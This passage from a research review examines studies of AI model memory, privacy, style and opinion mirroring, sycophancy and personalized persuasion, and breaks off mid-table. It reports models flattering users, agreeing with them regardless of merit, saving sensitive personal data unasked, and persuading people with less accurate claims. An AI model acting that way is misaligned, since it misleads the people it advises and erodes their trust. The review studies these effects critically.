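| Information about me is out there that could invade my privacy | Higher, but not significant (p = 0.072) | No significant difference |
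| Three other statements about privacy | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Quoting and paraphrasing earlier conversations both made the chatbot seem more attentive and intelligent, but neither made people keener to go on using it. The evidence of harm to privacy is weaker. The average rating on every privacy question was below the midpoint, so people generally disagreed that the chatbot had intruded. Only one of the six questions produced a significant result. With two comparisons for each question, the chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck alone would be about one in four if the tests were independent. Most of the other differences pointed the same way. The paper reports no significant difference in privacy ratings between quoting and paraphrasing, so it doesn't establish that paraphrasing is safer.

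The researchers then interviewed 15 of the participants. Several had been surprised that the chatbot remembered their answers, even though the consent form had stated that it would store them. One recalled thinking "oh shit, they record everything", before deciding that it hardly mattered for dental hygiene. Another had always assumed that chatbots store data and did not find the references intrusive. Some said their concern faded after the first time. These responses fit the view that people object to unexpected knowledge. But a participant who never flossed was slightly embarrassed when the chatbot brought it up, so surprise was not the only problem.

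People disagreed about which kind of reference was more intrusive. One preferred quotation because it suggested that the chatbot had only stored and repeated their words, whereas a paraphrase would mean that it had processed them. Others called quotation creepy or felt it was meant to make them feel guilty. When the researchers showed them all three versions, ten people ranked paraphrasing first, five ranked quotation first, and all 15 ranked the control chatbot last. Some people who had used the control chatbot said they had simplified their answers or been reluctant to share because it didn't seem to listen.

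This was a mild test, because flossing is not a very sensitive subject for most people and the chatbot used users' answers only in conversations about flossing. A current assistant can bring up details from earlier conversations on any subject.

### What ChatGPT writes down

Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users had requested their data from OpenAI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated it for research. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, with a total of 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations.

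The finding that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries unasked is approximate, because it comes from a search of users' messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "store". The search could miss requests worded differently, or wrongly count a message about a grocery store. But it found only 84 possible requests, so there is little doubt that ChatGPT usually creates entries without being asked.

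The paper also reports that 28% of the entries contained personal data and 52% contained psychological information. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the entries and checked samples by hand. Its labels matched the human coders' 74% of the time for personal data and 93% for psychological information, so the 28% figure is less certain.

Both labels cover a lot of ordinary material. A name is personal data under the GDPR. Of the entries with psychological information, 73% recorded a desire, which includes everyday preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded an emotion. But some entries were intimate. One recorded the user's fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions, and another recorded that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

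More troubling, about 7% of the entries (roughly 140) contained information that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI's documentation says that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. But the researchers found fewer than 140 requests across all the entries. If the labels are roughly right, ChatGPT saved dozens of the sensitive entries without a request.

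Most of the entries were faithful to what people had said. GPT-4o rated 77% of them as stating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. For example, a user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana". Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. The paper also gives a figure of 84%, but this is less informative. Its method section describes the measure as the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's messages, and common words could match by accident.

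These results cover only ChatGPT's saved memories. The summaries that its newer background process creates could contain a different balance of stated and inferred facts.

### A memory unlike a friend's

People often judge an assistant's memory by comparing it with a person's. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, who described its memory as more detailed and accurate than a human's, less forgetful and without emotion. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They still thought memory could help build a relationship with it, as it does between people.

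Forgetting helps people get along. Ruth can say something foolish to a friend and expect him to have lost most of the details by next month. An assistant's saved entry doesn't fade, so the assistant may bring up her remark long after she has changed her mind. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted memories to delete themselves after a set time, and another wanted to keep recent memories separate from long-term ones.

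Most participants in the field study by Wang and colleagues still wanted memory after reading their entries. This is compatible with the unpleasant surprise that Chen and colleagues found, because someone can dislike finding an entry and still want the feature. Twenty interviews also can't show how common that surprise is among users in general.

Users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are often more enthusiastic about memory. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who used apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Several said the chatbot's recall of past conversations made them feel heard, and some had told it more than they intended. At least two were more worried about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much data. However, these people had sought a relationship, and some were more guarded with ordinary assistants. One described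 ChatGPT as a "very intelligent box" for putting information into.

In another interview study, *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), a participant who had shared their grief with a chatbot took its recall of earlier conversations as a sign of understanding. Such accounts partly support the critics' case, since they suggest that people can treat retrieved text as evidence that someone cares. They are also consistent with the small rise in disclosure that Akbulut and colleagues found with memory. But people can't easily tell afterwards what made them open up, and a kind tone may have mattered as much as the memory.

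Another participant in the same study felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration but did nothing about the problem. The complaint was about empathy rather than memory, but it would also apply to the reply that used Ruth's divorce only to offer sympathy.

### Relevance and timing

When people explain why they liked or disliked a reference to an earlier conversation, they often mention whether it helped with the task. In *Biased or Personalized?* (Entezami and Endres, 2026), 20 people aged 19 to 36 built personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. One was pleased that ChatGPT already had information about her professional skills from earlier work on her résumé. Another said she would get annoyed if it kept referring to something specific from an unrelated request.

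Of the fourteen participants who had saved memories to read, some wanted ChatGPT to remember their project but not their personal lives. One was happy for it to remember a project's code but added, "I want it to feel like a machine". This preference is notable because personal facts are useful for making a personal website. Other participants were content for ChatGPT to collect whatever it needed.

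People can judge relevance only when they notice that an assistant has used information about them. Thirteen of the 20 people interviewed noticed personalization, and all their examples concerned the text of the website. In a separate experiment, Entezami and Endres gave two models website requests that differed only in the user's name and age. The text, color schemes, and code structure all changed. Nobody in the interviews mentioned personalized color schemes or code structure.

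An assistant can also bring up a relevant fact at the wrong moment. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked "are you okay?" because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink to cool down, and their companion reminded them not to have anything cold. Both companions remembered correctly but ignored what the user was doing or asking for at the time.

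Some of the same people were delighted by follow-ups on things they had shared. The karaoke singer liked it when the companion asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried, which showed that it remembered without saying so. Others complained of too little memory, such as a user who had to supply the same materials again during a task.

Guo and colleagues used these accounts to write instructions for a model to check whether a remembered fact was still true, whether the user would allow its use and whether it would help now. They tested the instructions on 80 invented situations. In one, a student who had been anxious about an exam wanted to celebrate finishing it. Without the instructions, a model suggested setting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, and so reminded the student of both. With the instructions, it congratulated the student and suggested a film or a good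 meal.

The instructions could also make a model too cautious. One user was losing sleep over "that thing" and had two known worries, a delayed project and a lease. The model replied that it could not guess and named neither, although mentioning both would have helped the user explain.

Two AI judges preferred the replies written with the instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The judges often disagreed, and no users rated the replies, so it is still unknown whether people would welcome memories chosen this way. None of these interview studies randomly assigned people to receive relevant or irrelevant references, so the evidence that relevance matters comes from what users report. In White's experiment with marketing emails, explaining the fit made very personal messages more acceptable, which indirectly supports those reports.

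### Sensitive subjects

Sensitivity has stronger experimental support. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 people chat twice with a chatbot, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to some as a friendly companion that would remember what they shared, and to the others as a friendly stranger that would not. Each person had one conversation about loneliness and lost relationships and another about books, music and cooking, in random order.

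When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt less comfortable opening up to the companion than to the stranger (5.20 against 5.92 on a seven-point scale). Among those who talked about hobbies first, comfort did not differ significantly between the two chatbots on either day. They also enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion (5.70 against 4.77). Several participants said that easy topics had given them time to get used to the companion.

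The companion had nothing to remember in the first conversation, so a recalled fact can't have caused the discomfort. People may have disliked the promise to remember, but the two introductions differed in more than memory, so they may also have disliked a new chatbot acting like a friend. The experiment shows that sensitivity matters when a chatbot presents itself as a companion with a memory, but not how people react when an assistant brings up something sensitive weeks later. The stranger's promise was also not quite true, since the researchers logged its conversations for debugging and word counts, so people's comfort came from what they believed about storage.

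Deciding which facts are sensitive is hard. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Some resemble the data that the law specially protects, such as health and political or religious beliefs, but others do not, such as a poor opinion of oneself, feelings of shame or loneliness, and tension with people outside the family.

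Circumstances can make an ordinary fact sensitive. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in tech, but not that she is looking for another job while still employed. A filter limited to legally protected categories would miss the job search, and probably Ruth's divorce too. Some people had revealed more than they meant to because they were distressed, short of sleep or intoxicated. Others had needed to share the information to get legal advice or help with their mental health, but wanted the assistant to use it once and then forget it.

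Xu and colleagues recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so their study can't show how common that wish is. It does show that a fact being useful in one conversation is not always a good reason to keep it for the next.

### Inferred facts and changes of setting

An assistant can also refer to something the user never said. If someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a model may infer things about her health and her relationship with her manager. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew such inferences from people's ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated about 12 inferences each, 215 in all. Participants chose half of these, and the tool added others that it had scored as especially sensitive.

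People were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences people found intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for the 12 they found intrusive but unsurprising. When one woman saw the inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows". She did not say it was wrong, but she hadn't expected the system to work it out from her conversations.

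The link between intrusiveness and discomfort isn't very informative because the two questions are nearly the same. The link with surprise is better evidence that people object to unexpected knowledge. But participants did not rate facts they had stated themselves, so the study can't show that they mind inferences more than stated facts. The best test of that difference is still from advertising, where Kim and colleagues found that people were less interested in a shop when its ad used inferred facts. For assistants, the evidence comes from interviews. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed compared having an AI infer things about them to "running naked".

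Inferences can also bother people because they are wrong or too broad. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 22 of the 215 inferences were inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 were accurate but uncomfortable. One participant complained that the system had turned a single request into a habit. A user of an AI companion told Guo and colleagues that it kept treating them as introverted, although they were sometimes outgoing. Correcting the label could help, but only if the user noticed it.

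Even an accurate fact can seem out of place when it moves from one part of a person's life to another. Twelve of the 18 participants in the inference study objected for this reason. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember her family or her feelings. Nine questioned whether the system needed a particular fact, and five objected because the subject was sensitive. These reasons overlap, since a fact about someone's family is more likely to seem unnecessary at work.

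Some people start a new chat to signal a change of context. One participant interviewed by Guo and colleagues had done this deliberately and did not want the companion to carry a personal problem into the new task. A student told Zhang and colleagues that earlier questions about combustion had turned up in unrelated coursework. Memory is useful because it carries over between chats, but when an assistant treats every new chat as a continuation, people lose a simple way to leave a subject behind.

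Few experiments have tested this with assistants. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbots used personal facts in conversations about relationships, where such facts belong. Ruth's divorce would be a harder case. She mentioned it herself and it is relevant to her savings, but it is sensitive and comes from a conversation about something else.

A fact can also move to a new setting when another company obtains it. The people who rated inferences were fairly comfortable with ChatGPT's provider using them to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58) or with outside services using them to act on the user's behalf (2.34). One participant said he had accepted less privacy in return for help with emails, but he had agreed to that exchange with the company that runs the assistant, not with an advertiser.

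## When an assistant mirrors a person's style or opinions

When an assistant mentions Ruth's divorce, she can tell that it has stored something she said. Mirroring is harder to spot, because a reply that sounds like her or agrees with her may simply seem like a good reply. An assistant can mirror her wording, tone, mood or opinions. When it advises her on her savings, mirroring her opinions matters most, because that can change what it recommends.

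### Mimicry before chatbots

People often copy each other's gestures and speech without realizing it, and they tend to like those who copy them. *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants preferred a researcher's helper who mimicked them to one who didn't. In another, waiters who repeated customers' orders got bigger tips than those who didn't.

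The same two researchers had already tested whether software could gain this advantage. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), students wore virtual reality helmets and listened to a digital figure present an argument about campus security. The figure copied the head movements of about half the students after a four-second delay, and for the rest it replayed the previous participant's movements. Students found the figure more persuasive and likeable when it copied them, although they knew it was a computer program. According to Jarrett (2005), in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*, 69 students took part, and the researchers left out eight who noticed the copying, so the result applies only to people who didn't notice it.

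*Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) examines how well people detect mimicry. In one experiment, paired participants each tried to distinguish their human partner from a computer using a single kind of movement. When the computer copied them, they identified the human less often than they would have by guessing. In a second experiment, people were more likely to detect an agent that copied their head movements like a mirror than one that copied them in other ways. Neither finding establishes that people turn against a mimic once they notice it.

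Later experiments cast doubt on the benefit of mimicry. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) at first found slightly more rapport with a virtual character that copied people's head and upper body movements. In a second study of 40 people, with methods and analysis they had committed to in advance, mimicry had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on how often people followed the character's advice in a maze. These researchers also excluded everyone who noticed the mimicry. In their first study, 11 of 36 people noticed when the character copied them after one second, but only one of 26 did when it waited three seconds.

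Mimicry can make people rate an assistant lower even when they don't notice it. In *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* (Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues, 2020), 117 people talked to a virtual man. With some of them, he copied their head movements like a mirror image. With others, he turned to his own left when they turned to theirs, so they saw him move in the opposite direction. People rated him lower when he did this than when he didn't copy them at all, yet nobody reported noticing the mimicry. Mirror-image copying did not get significantly higher ratings than no copying in the planned analysis, though some later analyses were more favorable to it.

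Casasanto and colleagues also explain why older studies may have exaggerated the advantage of mimicry. A helper told not to mimic must suppress a natural habit and may seem stiff. Participants may then have disliked the stiff helper more than they liked the mimic. If so, an assistant's reply in a jarringly different style could put Ruth off, while a closer match than usual might gain the company very little.

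### How researchers measure a match in style

Text has no head movements to copy, so researchers look for mirroring in the words. The usual measure, language style matching, compares how often each side uses function words such as "I", "the" and "not". People choose these words with little thought, and researchers treat them as a sign of how someone is talking rather than what the conversation is about.

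Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, use nine classes of function words: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers. The match for each class is 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two messages use it. The match is 1 when the rates are the same and 0 when only one message uses the class. The table shows this calculation for three classes, using invented figures for a message from Ruth and the assistant's reply.

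| Class | Share of Ruth's words | Share of the reply's words | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 12% | 8% | 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 |
| Articles | 3% | 9% | 1 − 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Negations | 2% | 2% | 1 − 0/4 = 1.00 |

These three average 0.77, and a full score averages all nine. The measure ignores slang such as "bucks", so a reply could copy the most obvious feature of Ruth's style and still score low. A high score also doesn't prove that anyone adapted, since two strangers who happen to write alike would also score high.

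Blevins and colleagues had 16 openly available models take over one speaker's part in film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written by learners of English. To account for chance matches, they compared each reply with one drawn at random from the same collection of dialogues. The models matched the previous speaker on function words significantly better than the random replies did in 44 of 48 comparisons. In 38 of the 48, the models also reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the original human had.

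These models received only the conversation so far and a request to continue it, with no instruction to mirror anyone. Some matching therefore seems to come from how language models work, without any stored information about the user or any decision by a company to build rapport. Models trained to follow instructions, as assistants are, generally matched less than models without that training. The exception was proper nouns, which they repeated more often than the humans did.

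### A chatbot that kept adjusting its style

Earlier research suggested that people would like an assistant more if it matched their style more closely. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019) cites a study in which people liked whichever agent shared their conversational style. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites another in which users trusted a voice agent more when its style matched theirs.

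Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, predicted a similar benefit and found the reverse. They had 162 people in the United States chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot. One version kept the same style throughout, with instructions to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other, software analyzed the function words in the user's last five messages before every reply and turned the result into an instruction for the chatbot, such as to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone. Participants did not know which version they had.

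People were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot than with the static one (d = 0.35, about a third of a standard deviation), and they found it less personal and less humanlike. They even thought it adapted less to their way of talking, rating it 3.74 out of 5, compared with 4.14 for the static chatbot (d = 0.48).

Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot seemed incoherent. If it was chatty in one reply and formal in the next, people may have felt that it had no settled character and so could not seem attuned to them. This fits the study's finding that, on average, the two chatbots matched users' function words about equally well, although the static chatbot's match declined over the conversation while the adaptive one's held steadier. People were therefore comparing two chatbots that both mirrored them, one with fixed instructions and one whose instructions could change at every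 turn.

The explanation is still a guess, because the experiment did not vary how abruptly the style changed. The researchers asked participants whether the chatbot's style had been consistent, but the paper doesn't report the answers, which would have been a useful check. Instructions like "Be casual" may also have been too crude a translation of a person's rate of pronouns and articles, and the small model behind the chatbot may have overdone it. Or people may just have preferred a moderately formal chatbot. Researchers could separate these possibilities by keeping the average match the same and changing the style either suddenly or gradually.

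The finding of lower satisfaction is also less certain than it looks. Brandt and Wang compared the two styles on seven main outcomes and found significant differences on three, but none would remain significant under the correction for multiple comparisons that they apply in another analysis. The result for perceived adaptiveness is stronger (p = 0.003). The safest conclusion is that this kind of covert style matching did not help.

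The same experiment varied the chatbot's picture. People who described a character for the software to draw felt more rapport than people who picked one from a gallery (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5). Brandt and Wang conclude that visible control builds more connection than hidden mimicry. But neither group differed significantly from people whose chatbot had no picture, so designing a picture may have added little.

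### Matching a mood

Mood mirroring is the least studied kind here, partly because its effect is hard to isolate. *Achieving affective human–virtual agent communication* tested a virtual agent that imitated people's positive expressions. The study could not separate the effect of being imitated from the effect of seeing a positive expression, which tends to cheer people up anyway. An agent that copied sad or neutral expressions would be a better test.

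Research on pairs of people suggests that mirroring a positive mood differs from mirroring a negative one. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* describes work in which partners who trusted each other repeated more of each other's words. Positive words accounted for much of this pattern, and sharing negative words went with lower trust. These are correlations, and partners who distrust each other may simply have more to complain about.

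Matching a person's bad mood could also do harm unrelated to trust. Krook was concerned that the chatbot had reinforced the despair of the Belgian man who died, and someone in that state might well feel understood by such a chatbot.

### Agreement with and without flattery

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separately varied what an agent said and how warmly it said it. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every agent started with a neutral overview and asked for the person's opinion. Some agents then took the person's side and played down the other, while the rest kept presenting both benefits and risks. To vary warmth, some agents praised the person with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the others stayed neutral and professional.

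After the chat, people rated how artificial or insincere the agent seemed and whether it seemed to be pretending to please them. The researchers reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score. They also asked people's opinions of self-driving cars before and after the chat.

| Agent | Authenticity, 1 to 7 | Share who kept or strengthened their initial view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary, agreed with the person | 3.55 | 67.9% |
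| Complimentary, gave both sides | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral, agreed with the person | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral, gave both sides | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreeing with people made the complimentary agent seem less authentic and the neutral agent seem more authentic. Sun and Wang argue that people accept one friendly signal at face value but suspect a strategy when an agent both praises and agrees with them. They conclude that agreement lowers trust in a complimentary agent and raises it in a neutral one. They base this on a statistical model in which perceived authenticity affects trust, and don't directly compare how much people trusted the four agents.

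The pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much. The difference between agreement's effects on the complimentary and neutral agents was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but judging by the published averages and standard errors, neither effect is clearly distinguishable from chance by itself. The agents also differed only slightly in manner, with people rating the complimentary ones 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

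Agreement had a clearer effect on reactance. People who talked to an agreeing agent were less irritated and looked for fewer flaws in its replies than people who heard both sides (2.09 against 2.75 on the combined scale). Praise from the agent made no significant difference to reactance. Not being contradicted is more pleasant, but Ruth would be worse off if she stopped looking for flaws in advice about her money.

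The experiment provides little evidence that agreement changed minds. Opinions of self-driving cars did not shift significantly overall. The shares in the last column of the table suggest that an agreeing agent helped people keep their views, especially if it was neutral. But these shares include everyone whose rating didn't change, and the paper reports no significance test for them. Most of the people the agents could have influenced changed their rating by a point or less.

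### When the assistant knows more about the user

Sun and Wang's agents agreed because the researchers had told them to. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more sycophantic when they have information about a real person. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot for the questions they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each.

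The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged that the writer was in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A model's reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at any wrongdoing. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile, which consisted of a summary of the same history and an instruction to personalize. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each type of context.

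| Model | No context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profile had by far the largest effect on Gemini and Claude, although it contained no more information than the full history it summarized. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalize may matter more than the facts about the user. The first-day result in Akbulut and colleagues' trial also pointed to the instructions rather than personal knowledge.

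The researchers also gave the models long conversations that had nothing to do with any student. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, about as much as or somewhat less than with the students' own histories. It also did not depend significantly on how well a model had inferred a student's personality. Some of the increase therefore comes from the long context itself, rather than from a model learning what a particular person wants to hear.

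Mirroring political opinions, by contrast, depended on how well the model could infer the user's views. Two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. Each student rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the explanations reflected their own views. Giving the models the student's history made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it had inferred nothing.

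A student might find such an explanation fair and helpful, and the study did not check whether it left out anything important. The risk is that she sees only one version. Ruth would notice if an assistant praised her politics, but she cannot know which policy it would have chosen to explain to someone else.

Jain and colleagues studied what the models wrote but did not measure whether anyone trusted or followed it. The students did not supply the dilemmas, and the researchers had to build their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the companies' memory features directly. All five models date from 2025 and have successors. GPT 5.1, the latest of them, showed no significant increase in flattery with either kind of personal context, so a model can know more about a user without flattering them more.

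### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because the model had become too sycophantic. Sun and Wang recount that the company called the model "overly flattering or agreeable" and acknowledged that optimizing for users' short-term satisfaction had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". This resembles the carelessness Klenk describes, except that OpenAI withdrew the update when it saw the result.

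OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory earlier the same month, so memory was an obvious possible cause. In a longer explanation that May, the company said that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase. Later results from Jain and colleagues are compatible with that statement, since the effect of a memory profile ranged from none to very large depending on the model.

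Much of the problem came from the model's personality rather than from personalization, since a model can flatter every user in the same way. It starts to mirror people when it calls one user's plan to quit her job wise and another's plan to stay in his equally wise. Memory can make this worse by giving the model a user's hopes before she mentions them in the conversation.

### Whether noticing makes the difference

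The evidence that mirroring works on people who don't notice it is weak, although critics who regard mirroring as false rapport often assume that it does, and that it repels people who notice. The early virtual reality result has not held up reliably, and Brandt and Wang's covert style matching seems to have made their chatbot less appealing. Rahman and colleagues' experiment with stock rankings, which adapted an AI's speaking style to the user's personality, tests more directly whether style changes decisions.

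There is even less evidence about people who notice the mimicry, because the experiments usually excluded them. Sun and Wang's study comes closest. Of the people whose agent both agreed with them and praised them, 26 expressed skepticism in their written comments, and one compared the agent to a "yes man". Jain and colleagues cite a study of chatbots trained on people's own social media posts, which many participants called creepy, invasive and uncanny. They may have objected to the use of their posts as much as to hearing themselves echoed.

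People can also notice that an assistant agrees with them without recognizing that it is mirroring them. One man in Sun and Wang's experiment saw that the neutral agent was agreeing with him, but he didn't think it was programmed to. He thought he was "making good points", when the agent had been instructed to take his side whatever he said. He might have become suspicious if it had praised him.

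How people explain the agreement may therefore matter more than whether they notice it. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same agreeable agent and telling only some of them that it agrees with whoever is talking to it. If those participants trusted the agent less, the others had probably taken its agreement as a judgment on their arguments.

Ruth can run a rough version of this test herself. She could ask about the two accounts in a new chat with memory switched off, leave out her hopes for a raise, and see whether the assistant still brings up extra income. Jain and colleagues propose that models could automatically compare a personalized answer with the one they would give with no context.

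## Whether personal cues change decisions, and whether people notice

Ruth can test whether an assistant changes its advice when it knows more about her, but not whether the personal version changed her mind, because she makes the decision only once. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving one group personalized messages and another group the same messages without the personal part, then comparing what the groups decide. Few have done so. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization, and other studies that have used it report conflicting results on whether it works.

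### Ads and debates in which tailoring seemed to help

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments with a total of 1,788 people for *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They concluded that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychology were more influential than untailored ones. In the first experiments, an OpenAI model wrote iPhone ads for opposite personality types, such as an "extraverted and enthusiastic" person and a "reserved and quiet" one. Participants rated which ad in each pair was more effective and then took a personality test.

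In the larger of these experiments, with 471 people, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion preferred the extravert's ad more strongly, by 0.29 standard deviations. The effects were smaller for conscientiousness (0.20) and openness (0.16), and there was no effect for agreeableness. Knowing that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference.

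The evidence that personal cues change how much people spend or donate is weaker. In an experiment with 192 people, participants were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the ad aimed at extraverts for each standard deviation they scored higher in extraversion. But they saw several ads and could compare them. When 320 people each saw only one phone ad and one speech on climate change, a good match between message and person improved their ratings but had no significant effect on how much they said they would spend or donate.

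Most of these experiments also compared a matching message with one written for a different kind of person. A better response to the matching message could mean that the match appealed to people or that the mismatch put them off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) separated the two possibilities by testing personalized, generic and wrongly personalized appeals for donations. The wrongly personalized appeals did worst in both studies, while the correctly personalized ones raised more than the generic ones in only one. Matz and colleagues included generic ads in their last experiment, and they count the result as further support for tailoring.

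In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held live debates with either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it.

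That figure includes any advantage GPT-4 has over human debaters without using personal information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without that information isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were 48.7% higher with tailoring, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The paper originally reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error, which changed the value to p = 0.07, and acknowledged that the comparison cannot establish a benefit from personalization (*Author Correction*, 2026). The experiment had only about 150 debates of each kind, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

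The two comparisons are easy to confuse. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published the month after the correction, cites the 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

### Political studies in which it added little

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments large enough to detect even a small effect. The experiments involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models, which argued for set positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In one form of personalization, the model received the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In others, the researchers also used nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party, to train the model or to select its replies.

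Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no version added more than 1 point. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Appeals reframed around moral values did worse than the simple instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. On this evidence, dubious figures stated confidently are a bigger risk to Ruth than a mention of her divorce.

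Smaller studies have had similar results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customized messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had earlier found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographics, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they stress that they tested one model and one way of instructing it, and that other approaches might work.

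Research by Hause Lin and colleagues shows how a missing comparison group can mislead. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin's team ran three experiments in which chatbots personalized their political arguments to people's stated preferences. A later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. The team then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalized answers, and found no significant difference. In the first three experiments, the arguments themselves may have persuaded people, or the chatbots may have personalized more with people who were easier to persuade.

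Yazan and colleagues raise the same problem with an experiment in which conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories, since every conversation meant to change a belief was personalized. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a follow-up with 955 people. The conversations reduced belief by about the same amount whether or not the AI used a humanlike tone, and whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human expert. The paper attributes the effect to the content of the messages.

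### An assistant that argued against the experts

Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment that did include an untailored assistant. They told 407 people in the UK about an invented city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project and recommended setting aside money for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

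The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. For half the participants, it also said in each answer that it would explain things "based on your background", named their work, studies or hobbies, and drew analogies from that field. The researchers varied warmth separately. The warm assistant greeted people, praised their questions and added emojis.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | People who first approved the budget and then rejected it |
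|---|---|---|
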